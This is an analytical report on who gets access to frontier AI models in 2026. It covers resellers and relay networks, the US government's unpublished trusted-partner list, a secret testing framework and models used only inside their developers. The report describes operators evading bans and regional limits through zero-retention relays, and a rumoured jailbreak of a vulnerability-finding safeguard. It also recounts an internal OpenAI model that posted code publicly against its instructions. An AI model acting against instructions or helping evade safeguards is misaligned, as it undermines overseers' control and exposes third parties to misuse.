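OpenAI uses identity for a different purpose. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot programme that gives users stronger hacking-related abilities based on who they are and how far OpenAI trusts them. The company explained that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone fixing a program or someone planning to attack it. OpenAI can't tell which from the text, so it wants to know more about the person. It still runs automated checks for suspicious activity,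 which makes sense because an identity check at sign-up doesn't establish who is typing a month later.

A developer can sometimes learn more about a user from their conversations than from the account. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been silently forwarding some requests meant for its own Kimi models to Claude and showing customers Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One customer uploaded surveillance records about a single person from hundreds of cameras in the Chinese city of Chengdu. Anthropic judged that this customer was probably affiliated with China's military. Anthropic had no account in the customer's name, and the customer believed they were using Kimi.

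### Account holders and end users

The account holder is the person or organisation whose account a request comes through. The end user is whoever asked the question or receives the answer. They are usually the same person when someone uses a chatbot at home, but they often differ in business use, where the developer may know the account holder well and know very little about the end user.

Resellers make it harder still for a developer to know who its users are. Anthropic described one reseller, a proxy network, that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In another case, Anthropic found that an apparent single customer was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated people, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Companies can also share a network. Some of the accounts that Alibaba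 used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it hard to attribute each account to one company.

A stolen API key can also hide a user from the developer, because the account is genuine and its records lead first to the victim. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI API keys during several break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

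Cloud platforms such as Amazon's put another company between Anthropic and the customer, and that company may know more about the customer than Anthropic does. The proxy networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, so banning an account on one doesn't stop the traffic on the others. Anthropic shares technical warning signs with cloud providers and other AI developers, which helps, but each company initially sees only its own part of the traffic.

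Many end users reach a model through somebody else's product. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. A developer that knew the studio's name and address would still not have known what its product did, and the people using the apps could not tell that Claude was writing to them.

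Some contracts deliberately limit what the developer can see. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers after processing them. A law firm or hospital can have good reasons to want this, but it leaves investigators with no past conversations to read. In May, Anthropic learned that a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, had combined a zero-retention service with connections through the United States to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. The researchers worked at civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

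The case came to light because an automated biology check blocked a request for help with a grant application, and because the platform's developers had also used Claude through accounts where data was retained. Anthropic concluded from this and similar cases that offering advanced biology features safely requires knowing about the account and the institution behind it, and storing at least some data.

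Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through companies with zero data retention.

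## The US government's unpublished list of trusted partners

Until June 2026, AI developers decided for themselves which organisations could use their restricted models. The US government then began approving users, starting with those of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It calls the approved organisations "trusted partners". As of early December, neither the government nor the two companies appear to have published a list.

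### The June executive order

The government was already testing some models before release. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share unreleased models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The agreements did not cover which customers could use the models.

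President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the government a part in choosing customers too. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, which would work roughly as follows.

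1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get the model early.

The order's text places the 30 days before the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model before everyone else, so a trusted partner could get a long head start on its competitors.

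*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the order with a draft that the administration rejected in May. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials had pushed for 14. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies had to consult, and ten days later the Commerce Department took the most drastic step of the affair.

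The order does not define a trusted partner. It gives only the purpose of early access, which is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. A separate passage directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order sets out no application procedure, gives rejected companies no right to an explanation, and does not require the partners' names to be published. The confidentiality rules it mentions protect the developer's model while the government has it.

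### From a ban on foreigners to a list of companies

On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A law firm's article on Mondaq says that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and that the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model.

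Anthropic could not tell which users were US citizens, so it switched off both models for everyone. The usual account details do not establish nationality, even when they are genuine. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect information about citizenship and nationality.

The government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic said it understood that officials knew of a way around the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. It also complained that nobody had shown it even a narrow jailbreak that had led to harm (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had read an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the government's action had a factual basis. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and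 academics raised concerns in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The critics may have been right, but outsiders could not rule out that the government had evidence they had not seen.

On 26 June a letter from Lutnick to Anthropic partly reversed the ban. It created an approved list for Mythos 5, and The Indian Express reported its main terms:

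- Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to give Mythos 5 to a listed company, including the company's employees who were not US citizens.
- It did not need one for its own employees who were not US citizens either.
- Licensing restrictions stayed in place for every company that was not on the list.

Suppose two American power companies both employed Canadian engineers, and only one company was on the list. Its Canadian engineers could use Mythos 5 that day, while the other company would have to wait for Anthropic to get a licence or for the government to change the list. An unlisted company with only American staff also had to wait, even though the original ban was based on nationality, because Anthropic restored the model only to organisations the government had approved.

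More than 100 companies and institutions were on the list, according to an anonymous source who knew about the directive. The source said they included many Fortune 500 companies (the largest US companies by revenue) and many members of Project Glasswing. The source put Glasswing's membership at about 100, but Anthropic's announcements imply about 200, so the source may have been counting only American members. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", which would have excluded foreign members such as BT.

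In his letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" in addressing the risks, but it was unclear what safeguards the company had added. Oddly, selected companies regained access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, so the approved list made a legal difference for only four days. By then the shutdown had disrupted customers abroad. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its Canadian teams' loss of access.

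### GPT-5.6 Sol's first customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day that Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5. OpenAI had planned to open its new models to everyone, but at the government's request it gave them only to a small group. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that roughly 20 customers had access to the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not named any of them.

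Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it had sent officials a list. AsiaOne reported that the administration had to approve each customer. Approval is more likely, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly about the government "picking the customers", which he probably wouldn't have done if officials had only received a list. The government may still have approved names that OpenAI suggested.

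OpenAI said the arrangement should not become the long-term default and that it expected a broader release within weeks. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The 20 or so customers had a head start of about two weeks, which is short for most businesses but could matter a lot to a security team looking for flaws before attackers do.

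### What the public could learn about the list

The government continued to approve users after the export controls ended. On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was deciding which companies got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, needed approval for their partners under a government programme called Gold Eagle.

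The table compares four restricted releases, starting with Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Start | Who approved the users | Number of organisations | Names published at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Anthropic | Over 50 outside Anthropic | 11 |
| Mythos 5, after the ban | 26 June | The Commerce Department | Over 100, according to one source | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | The administration, according to AsiaOne | About 20 | None |
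| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Unclear | Unknown | None |

Project Glasswing was secretive, but Anthropic did name its main partners. The public learned less once the government became involved. This may be partly because a company gains little by advertising customers whom the government could remove. The government may also have had security reasons for withholding names, as Anthropic may have had with Glasswing. But those reasons do not apply to the criteria for choosing partners, their number or the name of the office in charge.

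It is unclear which office keeps the list. The Commerce Department approved the organisations in the June letter. The executive order makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) responsible for designing the framework. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later dealt with OpenAI and Anthropic about sharing their models with Britain. Any of these bodies could keep the list, or each model could have its own.

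The government also hasn't explained how a company can join. The order suggests that a developer proposes partners and discusses them with officials, and the overlap between the June list and Glasswing suggests that already being Anthropic's partner helped a great deal. A company could also approach the government itself. WSGR Data Advisor's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, written by a law firm for its clients, advises companies that want to become trusted partners to "engage carefully", because officials might ask them for sensitive information and a commitment to continued collaboration. This advice is based on the firm's reading of the order and doesn't describe what any company has agreed to.

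By September, The Information was calling membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A company that failed to get in could not tell whether it had missed a requirement, applied to the wrong office or gone unnoticed. Its shareholders and customers would find it even harder to learn whether it had been considered.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives a hypothetical example of how the government could abuse this secrecy. Before an election, it could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee, without telling anyone. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. If it did, the excluded committee might never find out, because it could not see the list or compare the decision with published criteria.

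### Objections, and the White House's answer

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression objects to both the government's power and its secrecy. Its legislative counsel, John Coleman, said the lack of transparency raised questions about the rule of law. He also called AI an "expressive technology". If using a model is a way of speaking and finding information, a government that chooses who may use the best one also influences who can speak most effectively. That argument is stronger for a general model such as GPT-5.6 than for one a company wants mainly for scanning code.

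Altman's objection is narrower. He said extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he did not like the government choosing OpenAI's customers. Publishing the list and the criteria would address much of Coleman's complaint but not Altman's, because he wants OpenAI to choose. OpenAI did not name its customers either, so outsiders could know just as little about them if the company made the choice.

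Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, criticised the lack of any law, process or oversight behind the decisions. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the June list a practical interim step. But she worried that American companies still had no settled way to release new models widely, which could help China catch up.

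The White House says that participation is voluntary. The order supports this, since it rules out any mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. Formally, developers still decide whether to release their models.

Critics on the left and right call the system licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on 26 June that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval regime. The Center for American Progress agrees and regards the 12 June ban as an implicit threat to every other developer. The government had promised that there would be no licensing, but less than two weeks later it took two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours. OpenAI then gave up its planned launch at the government's request.

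No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company gave its own reasons for caution, including unforeseen risks if customers combined GPT-5.6 Sol with other tools. But Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had intended to open access that day, so its own caution does not explain the delay. A developer can legally refuse to cooperate, but after what happened to Anthropic, it would take a serious commercial risk by doing so.

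### The confidential testing framework

The administration finished the framework by 1 August, the order's 60-day deadline. An official confirmed this but did not describe the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on 3 August that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

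Officials discussed it with technology companies the next day, and some of its contents then became public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review would not cover lower-cost models whose weights anyone can download. That exemption would matter most to smaller and open-source developers. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had generally left those developers out when it previewed the framework. They had to rely on news reports to learn whether the rules applied to them, while their largest competitors could ask the people who wrote the rules.

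On 8 September news broke that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. The Center's Tim Harper told CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) that the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law. The White House did not respond to CBS's repeated requests for comment.

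CBS also reported that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in September, because Altman mentioned it in an interview and called the process "productive". Outsiders still can't tell what standard Astra had to meet, whether it did, or what OpenAI changed because of the review.

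Part of the framework could reasonably stay secret. If the test of hacking ability were published, a developer could train a model to do badly on it, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. The order classifies the benchmark for the NSA's use. But the government could publish the steps of the review, the deadlines, the criteria for trusted partners and the names of the models it has reviewed without revealing the test questions.

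Pressure from Congress continued in the autumn. Gold (2026) reported on 6 October, in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, that two Democratic senators had written to administration officials about the industry's influence on the framework. A week later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that basic questions remained open, including which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so his two pieces are not independent assessments.

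The public has lost another source of information about the government's tests. By August, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Some observers thought this could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics feared it would let politicians alter or suppress its findings.

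By early December the framework still did not appear to be public. On 3 December the White House announced dates for auditors and internal controls under its separate accord with AI companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The article does not mention the framework or the trusted partners.

### British testers and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The article drew on the Financial Times, which also reported that British officials were worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

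UK AISI did not know why it had been left out. Anthropic had not given it a reason, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. The export controls had ended two months earlier, so they were not an obvious explanation.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the problem in a September letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported. He added that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and argued that it could still test a range of models representing the industry's major advances.

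De Zoete had a point, since Astra was one of the strongest models available and testing it gave the British government a good idea of what a frontier model could do. But the institute could not learn from those results how Mythos 5.1 would behave or how well its safeguards worked. The government still had to rely on Anthropic's own account of a model that hackers might one day steal or copy.

The likely explanation emerged later in September, when Politico, as relayed by Mint, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that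 OpenAI's future models might also be affected.

UK AISI's early access to Astra does not disprove the official's claim, because OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the US government. If the American tests came first, OpenAI could have followed the policy and still given Astra to UK AISI before releasing it. Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain, because American companies already had it while British government testers were still waiting. The US government may not have finished its own tests, or it may have been satisfied with a release limited to American organisations, and Politico's report does not show which.

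The US government could find out who was using Mythos 5.1 and could ask to test it, but it published neither the users' names nor any test results. UK AISI knew that Mythos 5.1 existed and that all its users were in the United States, but it could not test the model. A published list of trusted partners would have given UK AISI some company names but no information about what the model could do.

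Agencies within one government can also differ in their access to a model, as the NSA and CISA reportedly did with Mythos Preview in April. "The government has the model" may mean that one agency has it and another relies on that agency's summary.

Keeping the model from UK AISI also deprived the public of a good source of independent tests. The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart and regularly publishes its findings, which the American centre had stopped doing.

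The restriction on British testing ended in October, after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits The Telegraph with first reporting the reversal. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so his statement does not show whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

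Narayan was confident that access would continue, but he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The agreement with Washington depends on a US policy that has no public written terms. A future request to withhold a model could again reach the developers without UK AISI hearing of it.

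## Models used only inside the company that built them

The developer of a frontier model has more privileged access to it than any other user. Its staff can use the model weeks or months before the first outside partner, sometimes in versions with no safeguards, and outsiders rarely know when that use began.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the testing organisation Apollo Research, that much is unknown about how companies use their own systems. Some internal models are early versions of the next product, but others will never go on sale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) lists several kinds, including models that monitor other models, helpful-only versions, and models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the result. Google's engineers have had an internal-only coding assistant, Gemini for Google, which Delaney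 and Acharya say was trained on the company's private data.

### Mythos Preview before its announcement

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic disclosed the date in the model's system card on 7 April. Early signs in training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's computer systems.

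Outsiders first heard of the model in March, from the draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally made public. Until then, even someone who had read all of Anthropic's safety documents could have missed it. In February the company had published a Risk Report, which assessed the dangers of its models and included an inventory of those in internal use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the report as an example of a company making such an inventory public. But the most capable model it discussed was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have finished the report before Mythos Preview was ready, but the inventory was out of date by the end of February at the latest.

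*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* uses Mythos Preview as its example of a model that a company deployed internally long before a possible public release. Anthropic's staff had the model for six weeks before it was announced, and at the announcement only the Glasswing partners officially had access. The public had to wait until 9 June for Fable 5, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, and lost access to it three days later.

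Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, before the announcement, and the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks this estimate is too high. Even a much smaller gain would have given Anthropic an advantage over competitors, who could not buy access to the model at the time.

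### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its staff had been using an unreleased model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports unwanted behavior by the model that the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring, then restored access for a limited group several weeks before the post.

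In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. People outside the company did not learn about the problems with the model's internal use until two months later, after OpenAI had dealt with them. OpenAI gave no exact dates for when internal use began, paused or resumed.

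Against its instructions, the model had also posted a better method for training a small language model to a public coding project. OpenAI quickly closed the contribution, but other participants had already seen it, and several record-setting entries built on it. OpenAI did not say whether those participants knew at the time that an unreleased model had written it.

### The model behind the mathematics manuscripts

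On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI had released GPT‑6 Astra days earlier.

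OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August, and the public heard of it 11 days later. The company said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. Competition was probably another reason for the announcement, because OpenAI had started work on the prize problems after hearing a rumour that someone else had solved two of them.

The work also shows how much more a developer can do with a model than an ordinary customer can. About 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof, and OpenAI used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem. At Anthropic's price for Fable 5, that much output would cost $6.5 million.

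On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more mathematical manuscripts from the model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. These results needed far less computing power than the Navier–Stokes proof. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Many outsiders could afford that much computing, but they could not use this model.

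Mathematics is convenient for demonstrating a secret model, because anyone with enough expertise can check a proof without using the model or trusting its developer. Computers can also check proofs if someone writes them in a formal language such as Lean. OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs and warned that some of the others might contain errors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* noted that nobody had independently verified the claims.

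Even correct proofs give only a minimum estimate of the model's ability in one subject. They do not show how good it is at hacking or biology, or what else OpenAI's staff use it for. OpenAI did not disclose the model's name or the prompts. In September it had claimed solutions to more than 100 other problems without identifying the problems, and some mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim without proofs.

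OpenAI had already run another internal model on ten mathematics research problems in February, according to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). On 1 August, about a month before Astra's release, Willison (2026) reported that ten more results came from "an internal version of Astra". Anthropic has an unreleased research version of Claude that has also done mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

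| Model | Known start inside the company | When outsiders learned of it | From what | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use from 24 February | March | A draft published by accident | None; Fable 5 followed on 9 June |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Undisclosed | May; problems in internal use on 20 July | A mathematical result, then a post about safety | Still internal on 20 July |
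| Internal version of GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed | By 1 August | Ten mathematical results | Astra released in September |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | Training from 28 August | 8 September | A mathematical result | Still unreleased on 6 October |

In all four cases the information came from the developer, once by mistake. No regulator or outside researcher discovered any of these models independently.

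### How much work the models do

The most detailed public figures on internal use come from Anthropic's 17 September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborates, which means it does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic had not found any area where Claude works with no human involvement.

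These figures are self-reported. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes how Anthropic produced them. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how far AI had automated it.

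Anthropic therefore chose the tasks, and its own models marked the results. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI judge AI's work and that there is no standard method. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come from marking errors alone, if Anthropic rated both months the same way. But the 26% may not be comparable with another company's figure. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce the measurement with outside validation.

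According to the post, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor must have blocked over 20,000.

Another automated system reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks and passes about 50 of them to people. At this scale, even Anthropic's staff have to rely on software to know what most of the company's agents are doing.

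Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to bring in outside evaluators with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. These evaluators might be able to check the numbers. But the headline figure covers Claude as a whole, so it does not show how much of the work Anthropic gives to models that outsiders can't use.

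### What companies say about their own rules

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of AI, surveyed developers about their rules for internal deployment. The survey covered OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These answers are self-reported too, and they differed widely:

- One respondent had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another required the same effort as for an outside release.
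- One had completed its external safety tests before using a model widely inside the company. Another had done them afterwards.
- One said it recorded everything that staff sent to its models and everything the models sent back, and kept the records for at least 30 days.

OpenAI referred to its published Preparedness Framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI said at the time that none of its models had reached that level.

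A company that doesn't keep records of internal use may be unable to find out later which employee asked a model for what, even if a regulator or its own board wants to know. The survey is older than all the models in the table above, and some rules have changed since. For example, Anthropic's 24-hour review dates from February 2026.

### Turning a lead in time into a lead in capability

If a company's staff are six weeks ahead of the public, the average speed of progress gives a rough estimate of how much better their model is likely to be.

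The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, six weeks amounts to a lead of about 1.7 points.

Progress can also be measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time for this task length at about four months. At that rate, a lead of *m* months multiplies the task length by 2^(*m*/4). If the best public model could do tasks that take a person an hour, a model six weeks ahead could do tasks that take about 76 minutes, and one six months ahead could do tasks that take 2 hours and 50 minutes.

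| Lead over the public | Points on Epoch's index | Length of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | About 1.7 | About 1.3 times as long |
| 15 weeks | 4 to 4.3 | About 1.8 times as long |
| 6 months | 7 to 7.5 | About 2.8 times as long |

The 15 weeks in the table is the time from when staff first used Mythos Preview to the public release of Fable 5.

The calculation assumes that progress is smooth, and that the public always has a model as good as the one staff had six weeks or six months earlier. Neither assumption holds, because real models arrive in steps. If the best public model is already several months old when staff get its successor, staff are well ahead of the public from the first day. Anthropic called Mythos Preview's test scores a "striking leap" over those of Opus 4.6, and said its gains were above the company's previous trend, so the calculation probably gives too small a gap for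 that model. But most of Anthropic's published tests are of the final version, and the early version that staff used in February may have been weaker.

An average also hides gaps in particular subjects, such as the one between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in hacking. Neither measure counts how many copies of a model a company can run. A customer with the same model as OpenAI would still struggle to match 10,000 agents working on one problem.

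In most cases outsiders can't do the calculation because they don't know the lead. OpenAI has not said when it began using its long-running model internally. Outsiders have no dates for models they haven't heard of.

### Whether the gap is growing

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the gap between internal and public models has changed. Delaney and Acharya warned in 2025, without giving figures, that it could widen because a company with an AI system that speeds up research has a strong reason not to sell it to competitors. In July 2025 Willison quoted a post by someone at OpenAI, who wrote that staff at companies like OpenAI usually know about new capabilities "months before anyone else". The writer added that OpenAI's latest mathematics result had surprised many of its own researchers.

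The dates in this section don't show a trend either. About a month passed between the first news of Astra's mathematics and its release, compared with 15 weeks for Mythos Preview and Fable 5, but those periods start from different events. The dates also cover only models that the companies chose to talk about or revealed by accident.

A simpler reason to think the gap has grown is that AI is improving faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. A model six months ahead could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long at the old rate, and 2.8 times as long at the new one. The gap therefore widens even if companies keep models to themselves for no longer than before, and they would have to halve that time to keep it constant.

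### The argument over delaying public release

In January 2025, METR, which tests frontier models, set out the main objections to secret internal use in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The paper argues that a powerful model can harm the public before it is released. A thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its developer did not intend. Tests shortly before release come too late to prevent any of these harms.

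METR also argues that people have a right to know what is coming so that they can prepare. Its example is a model that makes extremely realistic images. People who know that such a model exists can be suspicious of a shocking photograph they might otherwise believe.

Stix and colleagues are more concerned that a company could gain enormous economic and political power without anyone outside noticing. They argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at an AI company, so a system that can do their job is worth more inside the company than outside. The company with the best system then improves fastest, gets further ahead, and has even less reason to sell access. Their evidence was mostly about incentives, since little was known in 2025 about internal use. Anthropic's September figures support one step of the argument, that companies use their models heavily to build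 better ones, but not the prediction that companies will stop selling access.

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures, argues that the most dangerous moment comes when a company uses an AI system to build its successor, because a flaw in the first system's goals can carry over to the next. According to the post, delaying public release does not prevent this, and it leaves outside researchers, officials and rival companies with weaker tools and a poorer understanding of what AI can do. The post tentatively recommends against delaying a public release without also slowing development and internal use.

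One argument for delaying release is that it gives developers time to test. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model supports this, because the problems appeared only when staff began using the model, and OpenAI could pause access without affecting customers. But the incident also supports METR's point that internal use carries risks of its own. METR accepts that testing before release is necessary and objects only to relying on it. Testing also can't make up most of companies' use of their internal models. In one week in July, safety work used only about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, although Anthropic says this is a conservative estimate and that some safety research needs people more than computers.

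Protection against misuse is a stronger reason for delay. AI Futures tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That may be right, but a model can do a lot of damage without causing a global catastrophe. A release in February would have let attackers search for flaws with Mythos Preview before the software's maintainers had received any reports. Maintainers had still patched few of the reported open-source bugs by late May, so the delay helped but was far from sufficient.

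The AI Futures post concedes that delaying a release probably helps prevent misuse in the short term. It considers the effect over one to five years unclear, because a release gives the model to many more defenders as well as to attackers. It treats competition as possibly the biggest drawback of releasing a model early. Other developers could use the model in their own research or train on its answers, as several Chinese companies have done with Claude, and this would speed up the AI race.

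A developer can also tell the public about a model without releasing it, which would meet much of METR's objection. METR does not ask companies to announce every capability immediately. It compares the problem to a software flaw, which researchers often keep quiet until it is fixed. AI Futures thinks that even giving a model to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release, because people learn what AI can do by using it. But an announcement is much cheaper than a release and gives attackers much less to work with. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes model within 11 days, when it had an impressive result to show, but took far longer to disclose that it had suspended its own staff's access to another model.

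## Claude Fable 5 and downgrades the user could not see

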